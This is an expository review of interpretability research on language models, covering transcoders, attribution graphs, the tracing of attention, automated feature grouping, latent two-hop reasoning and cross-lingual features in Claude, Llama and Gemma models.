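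The team trained the largest transcoder for 18L, which had 10 million features in total, on about 3 billion tokens. They trained the largest one for Haiku, which had 30 million, on about 16 billion tokens, including finetuning text. They estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. For a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, they estimate 3,844 hours.

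The cross-layer design is partly a response to cross-layer superposition, and it shortens the paths through the graphs. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a seven-step chain of features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at layer 1. On an example of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

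The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but it may no longer match what the model does. It omits an interaction visible in the per-layer graph, where the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers.

Once the transcoder is trained, the researchers can build a replacement model, a copy of the original that uses the rebuilt outputs in place of the real MLP outputs and leaves attention unchanged. The copy of 18L had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts on which 18L was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest predictions. Still, they can't use a copy that disagrees with the original half the time to explain any particular answer. Small errors at one layer change the input to the next, and the differences build up.

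### Building a graph for one prompt

The team therefore makes a separate version of the replacement model for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, the numbers that set how much each attention head takes from each token. They also freeze the normalisation denominators, the numbers the model divides its activity by to control its scale. They then calculate the difference between each real MLP output and its rebuilt version, and add this difference back as a constant. These constants are the error nodes in the graph.

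The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes make up for anything the features miss, so even a very poor transcoder would match just as well. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it further away.

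Freezing the attention weights and the normalisation divisor makes the influence of one feature on another linear. Because features have replaced the nonlinear MLP layers, a feature's output can reach a later feature only by staying in the residual stream or passing through attention heads. The stream adds vectors together, each head multiplies them by a fixed matrix and a fixed weight, and the normalisation divides them by a fixed number. Doubling the earlier feature's activity therefore doubles its contribution to the later one.

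The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell})^{T} J_{\ell}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activity, $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and the vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the pattern the target responds to. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ combines every route from where the source writes to where the target reads. All the edges into a feature, including those from error nodes and the prompt's tokens, add up to its input before the threshold.

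Ameisen and colleagues' main example is an invented organisation. When 18L reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continues with "DAG". The three nodes below take their names from that case, but all the numbers are invented:

| Edge | Source activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" feature to "say D" feature | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| "say D" feature to the score for "DAG" | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
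| "Digital" feature to the score for "DAG" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Suppose the weight of 1.5 is the product of a match of 3 between what "Digital" writes and what "say D" responds to, and a frozen attention weight of 0.5. "Say D" has a threshold of 1 and no other input, so its activity is 6. The score for "DAG" is 3 + 1 = 4.

The graph can now be used to predict the effects of changing a feature. Ablating "say D" should lower the score from 4 to 1. Halving "Digital" should halve "say D" to 3 and the score to 2. If "Digital" fell to 0.5, "say D" would receive only 0.75, which is below its threshold, and would switch off. These predictions also assume that attention stays frozen. If halving "Digital" also cut the head's attention weight from 0.5 to 0.25, "say D" would receive 1.5 instead of 3, and the prediction from that edge would be wrong.

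A real graph has far more than three nodes. On average, 88 features are active on each token in 18L and 235 in Haiku, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the researchers calculate how much each node influences the output through all possible paths. In the invented example, three quarters of the input to "DAG" comes from "say D" and one quarter directly from "Digital", while all the input to "say D" comes from "Digital". "Say D" therefore has an influence of 0.75, and "Digital" has an influence of 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.

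For a whole graph, they take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix $M$. The influence along all paths is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

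In the last step, researchers label the features and group them by hand. They label each feature by looking at text that activates it and at the tokens it promotes, then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In the acronym example, three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The team treated them as one because all three promoted the same later features. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no automatic method covered every grouping they needed.

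### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues test whether Haiku works the same way by changing features in Haiku itself and comparing the effects with the graph. They chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

The intervention is complicated because each feature writes to many layers. If the researchers added a feature's vectors at each layer as the model ran, they could count its effect twice, since what the feature writes at layer 2 may cause part of what the transcoder rebuilds at layer 3. To avoid this, they use constrained patching. To suppress a feature over layers 1 to 5, for example, they take the MLP outputs from the original run, calculate how suppressing the feature would change them, and hold the MLP outputs of those layers at the new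 values. The later layers then run normally, except that attention patterns stay frozen.

With this method, the real test of a graph is whether it predicts indirect effects. Within layers 1 to 5, the MLP layers can't react to the change, so a direct effect on another feature in this range matches the graph by construction, and the match confirms only that the researchers did the arithmetic correctly. Even after layer 5, the graph's predictions of direct effects are unlikely to be wrong while attention is frozen. If the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically. Whether C and the word also become weaker depends on the original model.

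The effects that an attribution graph predicts may not occur in the original model. That model may contain other mechanisms, missing from the graph, that overwhelm the predicted effect. Or the chain of steps shown in the graph may not exist in the original model at all. Lindsey and colleagues call this second problem mechanistic unfaithfulness, meaning that the replacement model reaches the same result through a different mechanism. Accurate reconstruction can't rule it out, because a transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data perfectly and still compute those outputs differently. It might then fail on unfamiliar text.

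The researchers consider effects on the model's output the strongest evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and constrained patching doesn't fix them in advance. In the basketball example, 18L's graph has one path from "Michael Jordan" and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected from two parallel paths.

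These tests are lenient, however. The team usually changes a whole group of features at once, and often sets them to a negative multiple of their normal activity because setting them to zero has too little effect. In the acronym graph, reversing the activity of a group that promoted "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect, while setting it to minus five times its normal value had a clear one. The team also typically tries several layer ranges and uses the one with the largest effect. A successful test therefore shows that a group of features can push the output in the predicted direction, but is much weaker evidence of how strongly the group does so under normal conditions.

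### How well the method scores

The largest transcoder for 18L had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The error was 21.7% for Haiku, even with three times as many features. Errors in different models aren't strictly comparable, but Haiku's graphs probably leave more of the model's computation unexplained.

The researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight given to more influential nodes. Replacement is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt. In one example graph for 18L, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61, so error nodes supplied about a fifth of the weighted inputs, but 39% of the influence on the output began at an error node. With per-layer transcoders, completeness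 was almost the same (0.78) but replacement was only 0.37, because longer paths have more steps where an error node can enter.

Pruning reduces this coverage somewhat. For another acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70. Raising completeness to 0.87 required 236 nodes.

To check the edges, the team ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The effects on later features and the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of that agreement may be automatic, because each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, where constrained patching forces the direct effects. Influence through the graph also predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges did, and a feature's activity predicted it worst, as it had in Sonnet.

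The most demanding test compared the local replacement model with 18L as a whole. The researchers made the same change in both and measured how activity shifted. One layer later, the shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The disagreement grew substantially over further layers, and the size of the shifts became unreliable faster than their direction. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test even though they reconstructed activity better.

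The individual case studies worked well even though the replacement model drifts away from the original within a few layers. This is probably because the case studies check whether a large change to a group of features moves the output in the right direction, whereas the comparison with 18L measures the detailed response of every layer. Most of these measurements also come from 18L. For Haiku, the main evidence that a graph is correct comes from the interventions on that particular case.

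### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. The examples they published come from that quarter. They call these examples "existence proofs" and a biased sample, and say that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. We can't infer from the one-quarter figure how often Haiku uses any of the published mechanisms, because the tools can miss a mechanism that is present.

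Sometimes the error nodes hide the whole computation. One prompt, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, asked Haiku to write malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had caused the refusal. Graphs also normally include only active features, so they can miss cases where a model gives an answer because a feature that would have prevented it stayed off. The team can find these cases by comparing two similar prompts with different outcomes, but only if they already suspect what is missing.

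Labels also depend on the researcher's judgement. When the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. A group labelled "say 'during'" would therefore combine several more specific features, and the researcher has to decide that the differences don't matter. Even in simple addition, where the team could check every possible input, they found they had mislabelled many features. For example, they thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

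The biggest gap in the graphs was attention. They show what information a head moved between tokens, but not why the head attended to those tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to the letter B in the list of options, but left out how Haiku had picked the option with 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that earlier attempts to connect features into circuits had also treated attention as a constant.

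Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance that they would have missed one.

### Explaining attention

Anthropic's researchers addressed the attention gap four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly a head attends from one token (the query) to another (the key). Before the scores for different tokens compete with one another, each score depends on just two residual stream vectors, $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$, and a fixed matrix. If features make up both vectors, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

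$$\mathbf{x}_q^{T} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\;\mathbf{v}_i^{T} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of features $i$ and $j$ at the query and key tokens, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are their directions. A large term means this pair of features makes the head attend.

The researchers also needed to know which attention heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, but the researchers gave up the linear treatment of MLP layers that transcoders had made possible.

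On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads copies information about "Aunt" onto the token "Sally", where a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle becomes active. At the second "Aunt", another set of heads attends to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature only in the attention calculation of the relevant heads (about 3–10% of all heads). Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

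This result has a precedent in small two-layer transformers without MLP layers. These contain "induction heads", which repeat earlier text by finding a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Haiku has the same two-step arrangement. With "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" at the current token matched features for "token after 'Mary'" at the earlier one, as in the small models. The heads also matched on a broader category, the names of aunts and uncles. The Haiku result therefore extends the small-model finding, although the evidence comes from a few closely related prompts and the team left out the role of word order.

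In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option on which "correct answer" features were active. When the team suppressed those features on option B and added them to A or C, Haiku's answer changed accordingly. But error nodes obscured how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct.

When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend when the colour fits the fruit and others when it doesn't. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. They could change the answer from yes to no just by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the inputs to these heads. The same heads appeared to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

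The method explains why a head gives one token a high score, but it doesn't automatically explain why that token scored higher than the others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. It proposes splitting the space in which queries and keys interact into a small number of interpretable parts. In May 2026, Anthropic added an interactive tool for studying individual heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares this tool to the displays researchers already use for features.

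### Labelling graphs automatically

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours. That is quick for a single case but too slow for measuring how common a mechanism is, so several groups outside Anthropic have tried to automate the grouping of features, mostly on Gemma 2 2B.

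Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and asked it to form the groups. This cost between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In the first test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick out the only one of ten features that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. In the second test, it had to identify the texts that activated the group, and it scored about 82% for both human and automatic groups. The automatic groups had an advantage in the first test because GPT-5 mini had formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses.

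The procedure found a group for the intermediate fact in 97 of 100 questions that require one, such as the state a city is in. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues also used it to search for unexpected mechanisms. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another language model select ten for human review, and judged two interesting.

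Good descriptions don't guarantee that a group has the right effect. Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. Their program measures how each feature responds to a handful of related prompts and groups the features by fixed rules. To check the groups, they took questions about the capitals of 49 US states, suppressed the groups for the original state and amplified those for Texas. The answer changed to Austin in 40 of the 49 cases, compared with 38 when they used human-made groups for Texas and none when they used random features. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of meaning changed the answer to Austin in at most 6 cases.

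These interventions, unlike Anthropic's, let attention change in response, which makes a success more convincing. The human comparison is only partial, because the program supplied the groups for the other 49 states in both conditions. Birardi and Paulo also counted a success if any of several combinations of groups worked. The method did less well on some other subjects, redirecting 78% of answers about who wrote a book but only 19% of those about painters' first names, compared with 0% and 1% for random features.

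According to Patel and colleagues, ADAG (Arora and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, clustering them by their pattern of influence in the graph. If automatic grouping becomes reliable, researchers could count how often a mechanism appears across thousands of prompts, which the hand-made graphs of Haiku can't show.

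## Multi-step reasoning inside a single prediction

A language model asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" will probably answer "Austin". It may get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Or it may have learned to connect Dallas to Austin directly, because the two names often appear in the same text. Both routes give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it used.

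Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two facts to answer, and they call Texas the bridge entity because it links them. A model that reasons in writing can write "Texas" and then read it back. In the experiments described here, the model has to get from Dallas to Austin while predicting the next token, without writing down the intermediate step.

The difference affects whether correcting one fact in a model also corrects the answers that depend on it. If a developer edits a model so that Texas has a new capital, the model's answer about the capital of the state containing Dallas will change only if the model first identifies that state as Texas.

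### Two-hop questions in open models

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each step separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test whether the model performs the first step, identifying the singer, the researchers took the residual stream vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. They recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", then changed the prompt so it no longer referred to him, for example by replacing "Superstition" with "Thriller". If the model identifies the singer internally, that probability should usually be higher with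 the original prompt. At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

To test for the second step, they calculated whether a tiny change to the same vector, in the direction that most increases the probability of Stevie Wonder's name, would make the model's answer more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did so for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest; chance is 50%. So unlike the first step, the second did not improve with model size.

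The smallest model passed both tests on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But 46% is about what you would expect if the two results were independent (0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45), so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. The results for individual types of question are more informative because they vary widely. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts, the researchers' threshold for strong evidence. For others, there was almost no evidence of two-step reasoning. Yang and colleagues say their figures may be too low because they looked for the whole process at a single layer and a single token.

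These tests don't depend on whether the model gets the answer right. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) compared two-hop questions that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could complete each of the two facts correctly on its own. The study began with 82,020 questions and tested six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, it excluded questions that the model could answer with part of the prompt missing. For example, it excluded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model still output "Yoko Ono" when either "Imagine" or "the performer of" was left out.

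To find the bridge entity, they copied a residual stream vector from the question into a second prompt, which led the model to describe the entity the vector represented. For example, the vector from the end of "the performer of Imagine" might lead a model to describe John Lennon. This recovered the bridge entity for 46–75% of the questions the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 41–78% of those they got wrong. When the models failed, they had often identified the bridge entity but not got from it to the answer, such as from John Lennon to Yoko Ono.

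Biran and colleagues think the models often find the bridge entity too late. A fact about John Lennon, for example, may be stored in an early layer that the computation has already passed by the time the model identifies him. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity could first be read at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at about layer 12 when it answered wrongly. On correct answers, the final answer could first be read at about layer 14. The bridge entity appeared later on wrong answers in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

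"Hopping Too Late" tested whether models fail multi-step questions because they finish the first step too late. The test copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, which gave it a second pass through the layers in between. For 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on which token was changed, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This is a generous test, because a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers and a single success was enough. The result shows that these models often have what they need to answer the question, but not that lateness is the usual reason they fail.

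### Kobe Bryant in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that needs at least as many steps: "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Sonnet has to get from Bryant to his team or its city, from there to California, and from California to Sacramento. With a dictionary of features, the researchers could look for all these steps at once, instead of checking for one name chosen in advance.

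They wanted to know which features made Sonnet prefer "Sacramento" to "Albany", the capital of New York, which was its most likely wrong capital. For each active feature, they calculated the attribution score that they had also used on the prompt about John's feelings:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}), \qquad \mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\text{score}_{\text{Sacramento}} - \text{score}_{\text{Albany}}\big)$$

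Here $f_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are again the feature's activity and direction, and the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ describes how the difference between the two scores responds to a small change in the residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$. Suppose a feature has an activity of 3, and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the difference. Its attribution is then 0.6, so removing it should lower Sacramento's score relative to Albany's by that amount. This is only an estimate, because the later layers may not respond in proportion to such a large change. Ablation measures the real effect, but it takes a separate run for every active feature at every token. Since the two largely agree, attribution is useful for deciding which features to ablate.

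The five features with the largest ablation effects were for:

- Kobe Bryant
- California
- capitals
- Los Angeles
- the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team

Attribution picked out the same five features in a slightly different order. Sacramento and Albany are both capitals, so a feature that made every capital more likely by the same amount would not affect the difference between them. The feature for capitals ranked high, though, which suggests that later layers combine it with something specific to California.

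Looking only at the most active features would have missed these features. Across the prompt, the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

These features might affect any question about Bryant, even if the answer doesn't depend on them. To check, the researchers asked for the biggest rival of the team he played for (the expected answer is the Boston Celtics). The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected, since a team's rival doesn't depend on which state it plays in.

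Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". When they compared "Sacramento" with other tokens, they sometimes found features broadly related to trivia or geography, which might only steer Sonnet towards naming a city. On some other prompts, the important features mostly represented the words of the prompt or the coming answer, with no interesting steps in between. They suspect that in these cases Sonnet did most of the computation before or after the middle layer, the only one their dictionary covered. This would fit the results from open models, where the bridge entity could appear at quite different depths.

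Ablation also can't show whether the Lakers and Los Angeles features activated the California feature, or whether the name "Kobe Bryant" activated all of them directly.

### Dallas in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model's features activate one another. Lindsey and colleagues made one for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely. This group and the Texas features together activate "say Austin".

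The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through the Texas features. So Haiku works out the answer and recalls a familiar association at the same time, and both make "Austin" more likely.

The researchers then changed the features in Haiku itself, subject to the same limits as their other interventions. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unaffected. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku continue with something that wasn't a capital. Haiku therefore represents the place and the kind of answer separately, and either can change without the other.

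Both routes begin at Dallas, so suppressing it doesn't help to separate them. A better test leaves Dallas in the prompt and changes only the bridge entity. The researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in a second prompt and found a matching graph, with California features in place of the Texas ones. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

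If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change shouldn't have produced the capital of California. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the shortcut still favoured "Austin". The later part of the computation must be able to find the capital of whichever state it is given.

Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places and could change the answer to match. When the new place was not a US state, they had to activate its features more strongly. They suggest these features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had set up. If so, Haiku's mechanism for looking up capitals here may be partly specialised for US states rather than fully general.

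The swap shows that the Texas features can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much they normally contribute. As in their other tests, the researchers made a much larger change than removing the features. The shortcut alone might have been enough for Haiku to say "Austin".

### The same steps in Llama

Haiku's weights aren't public, so the nearest thing to an independent check is to ask an open model the same question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 50 questions about state capitals. It traces the influence of the model's own MLP neurons instead of training a transcoder. This removes one worry about the Haiku result, that the transcoder might have added the Texas step.

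On the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons that substantially influenced the answer. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups closely match Anthropic's categories, although the researchers knew those categories when they chose the neurons. They then multiplied each group's activity by numbers between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this could change Llama's top answer in line with the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, Llama named the capital of a different state.

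Scaling the activity of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group to somewhere between zero and twice its normal value could change Llama's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the full set of 50 questions. On the Dallas question, this means "Texas" instead of "Austin". Llama gives the state when the step from state to capital fails, which is good evidence that it had already retrieved the state.

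The use of neurons is surprising because most interpretability researchers consider them too muddled to trace. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the outputs of MLP layers, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed together. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, they needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the neurons' own activity instead. With a better attribution method as well, around 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely. Some individual neurons still don't closely match their group's label. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The groups are interpretable because their members overlap on the concept relevant to this question.

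The 23 neurons were selected by hand, and a person who expects to find a representation of Texas may well find one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore automated the process in *ADAG*. For each neuron, their program records which words of the prompt the neuron's activity comes from and which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects and keeps apart neurons with opposite effects on the output. Language models then describe each group and score the descriptions by the correlation between predicted and real behaviour, much as earlier studies did for single features.

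The researchers compared descriptions written by people and by the program for eight groups of neurons in the capitals circuit, including Dallas, Texas and "say Austin". Descriptions of the words a group responds to scored about 0.78 on average for both. Descriptions of the tokens a group promotes averaged 0.81 for the program and 0.65 for people. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because it writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. But the pipeline recovered the circuit without anyone choosing neurons one by one, so the earlier result doesn't depend only on what the researchers hoped to see.

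### How often does it work?

Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "routinely" takes intermediate steps of this kind, but they picked their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often it does. Patel and colleagues come closer to measuring this with automatic labels, which identified a group for the bridge entity in 97 of 100 graphs. But the open models in *Hopping Too Late* often retrieved the bridge entity and still got the answer wrong, so its presence doesn't prove that a model uses it.

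The alternative is to count correct answers to questions that have no shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models this way. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model than the Claude 3 Sonnet in the Bryant experiment and a different one from Haiku. The researchers didn't have the companies' training data, so they searched 4.8 billion public documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. That left 7,232 questions, such as which city hosted the Winter Olympics in the year a certain person was born.

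They told the models to fill in the answer without reasoning in writing, and dropped any case where a model wrote the bridge entity first. They also dropped questions that a model could answer without knowing whom or what the question was about. The score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knew both facts:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
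|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The very low overall scores mostly reflect the make-up of the dataset, because 96% of the questions go through a year. The gap between countries and years is more informative, because it shows that the same model can answer one kind of two-hop question most of the time and another almost never, even when it knows all the facts. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together. GPT-4o got 92.8% of the questions right when it could write out its reasoning, so the difficulty lies in combining the facts within a single prediction.

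On a similar set of questions without these precautions against shortcuts, the models scored about three times as high on average. The Dallas question would not have passed the filter, because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin, and the shortcut in Haiku's graph appears to use this kind of association. Two-hop questions about well-known places are therefore a poor guide to how often a model can combine facts it has never seen together.

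Some models can combine two facts to answer a two-hop question. The developers of OLMo 7B, a small open model, published its training data in order, so the researchers could confirm that the subject and the answer never appeared together in any training sequence. For 110 questions, OLMo knew both facts at some point in training, and it answered 13 of these two-hop questions correctly at some point. For 12 of the 13, it learned the two separate facts before it began to answer the combined question.

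These scores come from models released in or before 2024, and newer ones may do much better. But *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them, with failures that vary by subject.

Studies of open models found that they sometimes retrieve the bridge entity internally, but not reliably. The Claude studies confirm that this retrieval also happens in production models. The Haiku experiments add that the answer can follow the bridge entity when researchers change it, and that a shortcut can operate alongside the two-step route. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores suggest that retrieval is probably unreliable in Claude too, but they measure only answers, not mechanisms. We still don't know how often Haiku relies on the two-step route. We also don't know why Claude models fail when they do, because Sonnet knew the answer to the Bryant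 question and Haiku got the Dallas question right. To find out whether Claude also retrieves the bridge entity too late, someone with access to its weights would have to trace the questions it gets wrong.

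## Features shared across languages

The Dallas experiments were all in English. A model that also answers questions in French or Chinese could store the same facts separately for each language. It could also translate the question into English internally and translate the answer back. Or its middle layers could represent Texas in a form that isn't specific to any language. Work on open models had produced some evidence for each possibility by the time Anthropic published its study of Haiku.

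### The dispute over open models

In very small models, researchers mostly found units that track a language or a script. The one-layer transformer had separate features for Arabic and Hebrew script. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found single neurons for French and German text in models such as GPT-2 and Pythia. One of those studies also found a circuit that makes common German word sequences more likely when the German neuron is active. Units like these show that a model detects which language it is reading, but not how it represents meanings shared across languages.

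Wendler and colleagues looked for that in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Almost 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese, although that still came to 2.6 billion tokens. The researchers wrote short tasks with one obvious answer: translating a word, repeating a word, or filling a gap in a sentence. In one prompt, four French words are followed by their Chinese translations, and the model has to translate a fifth, "fleur", as 花 (flower). They chose Chinese words that, like their English translations, are a single token, so they could follow the probabilities of both words from layer to layer with the logit lens, which Yang and colleagues used to look for Stevie Wonder's name inside the same models.

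In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese one had any noticeable probability. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70, even though the task was to translate from a language other than English into Chinese. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. The pattern was the same in the smaller models and in the gap-filling task. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside that of the English word. The researchers suspect this is because every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with only 13% of the Russian words. When a language has its own tokens, the model may rely less on the English ones.

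It is tempting to conclude that Llama 2 translates into English and back. Wendler and colleagues stop short of this because of how the logit lens works. It scores each word $t$ by the dot product of the middle-layer vector $\mathbf{h}$ with that word's output vector $\mathbf{u}_t$:

$$\text{score}_t = \mathbf{u}_t\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

Any part of $\mathbf{h}$ that is perpendicular to all the output vectors has no effect on the scores, so the logit lens can't detect it. Until about layer 70, $\mathbf{h}$ was only weakly aligned with the output vectors, so it could hold a lot of information that the lens misses. An English word can also get the highest score when $\mathbf{h}$ represents a concept rather than an English word. If $\mathbf{h}$ represents the concept of a flower, "flower" will score higher than 花 as long as its output vector is closer to that concept. Wendler and colleagues therefore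 suggest that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages, because the model saw so much English in training.

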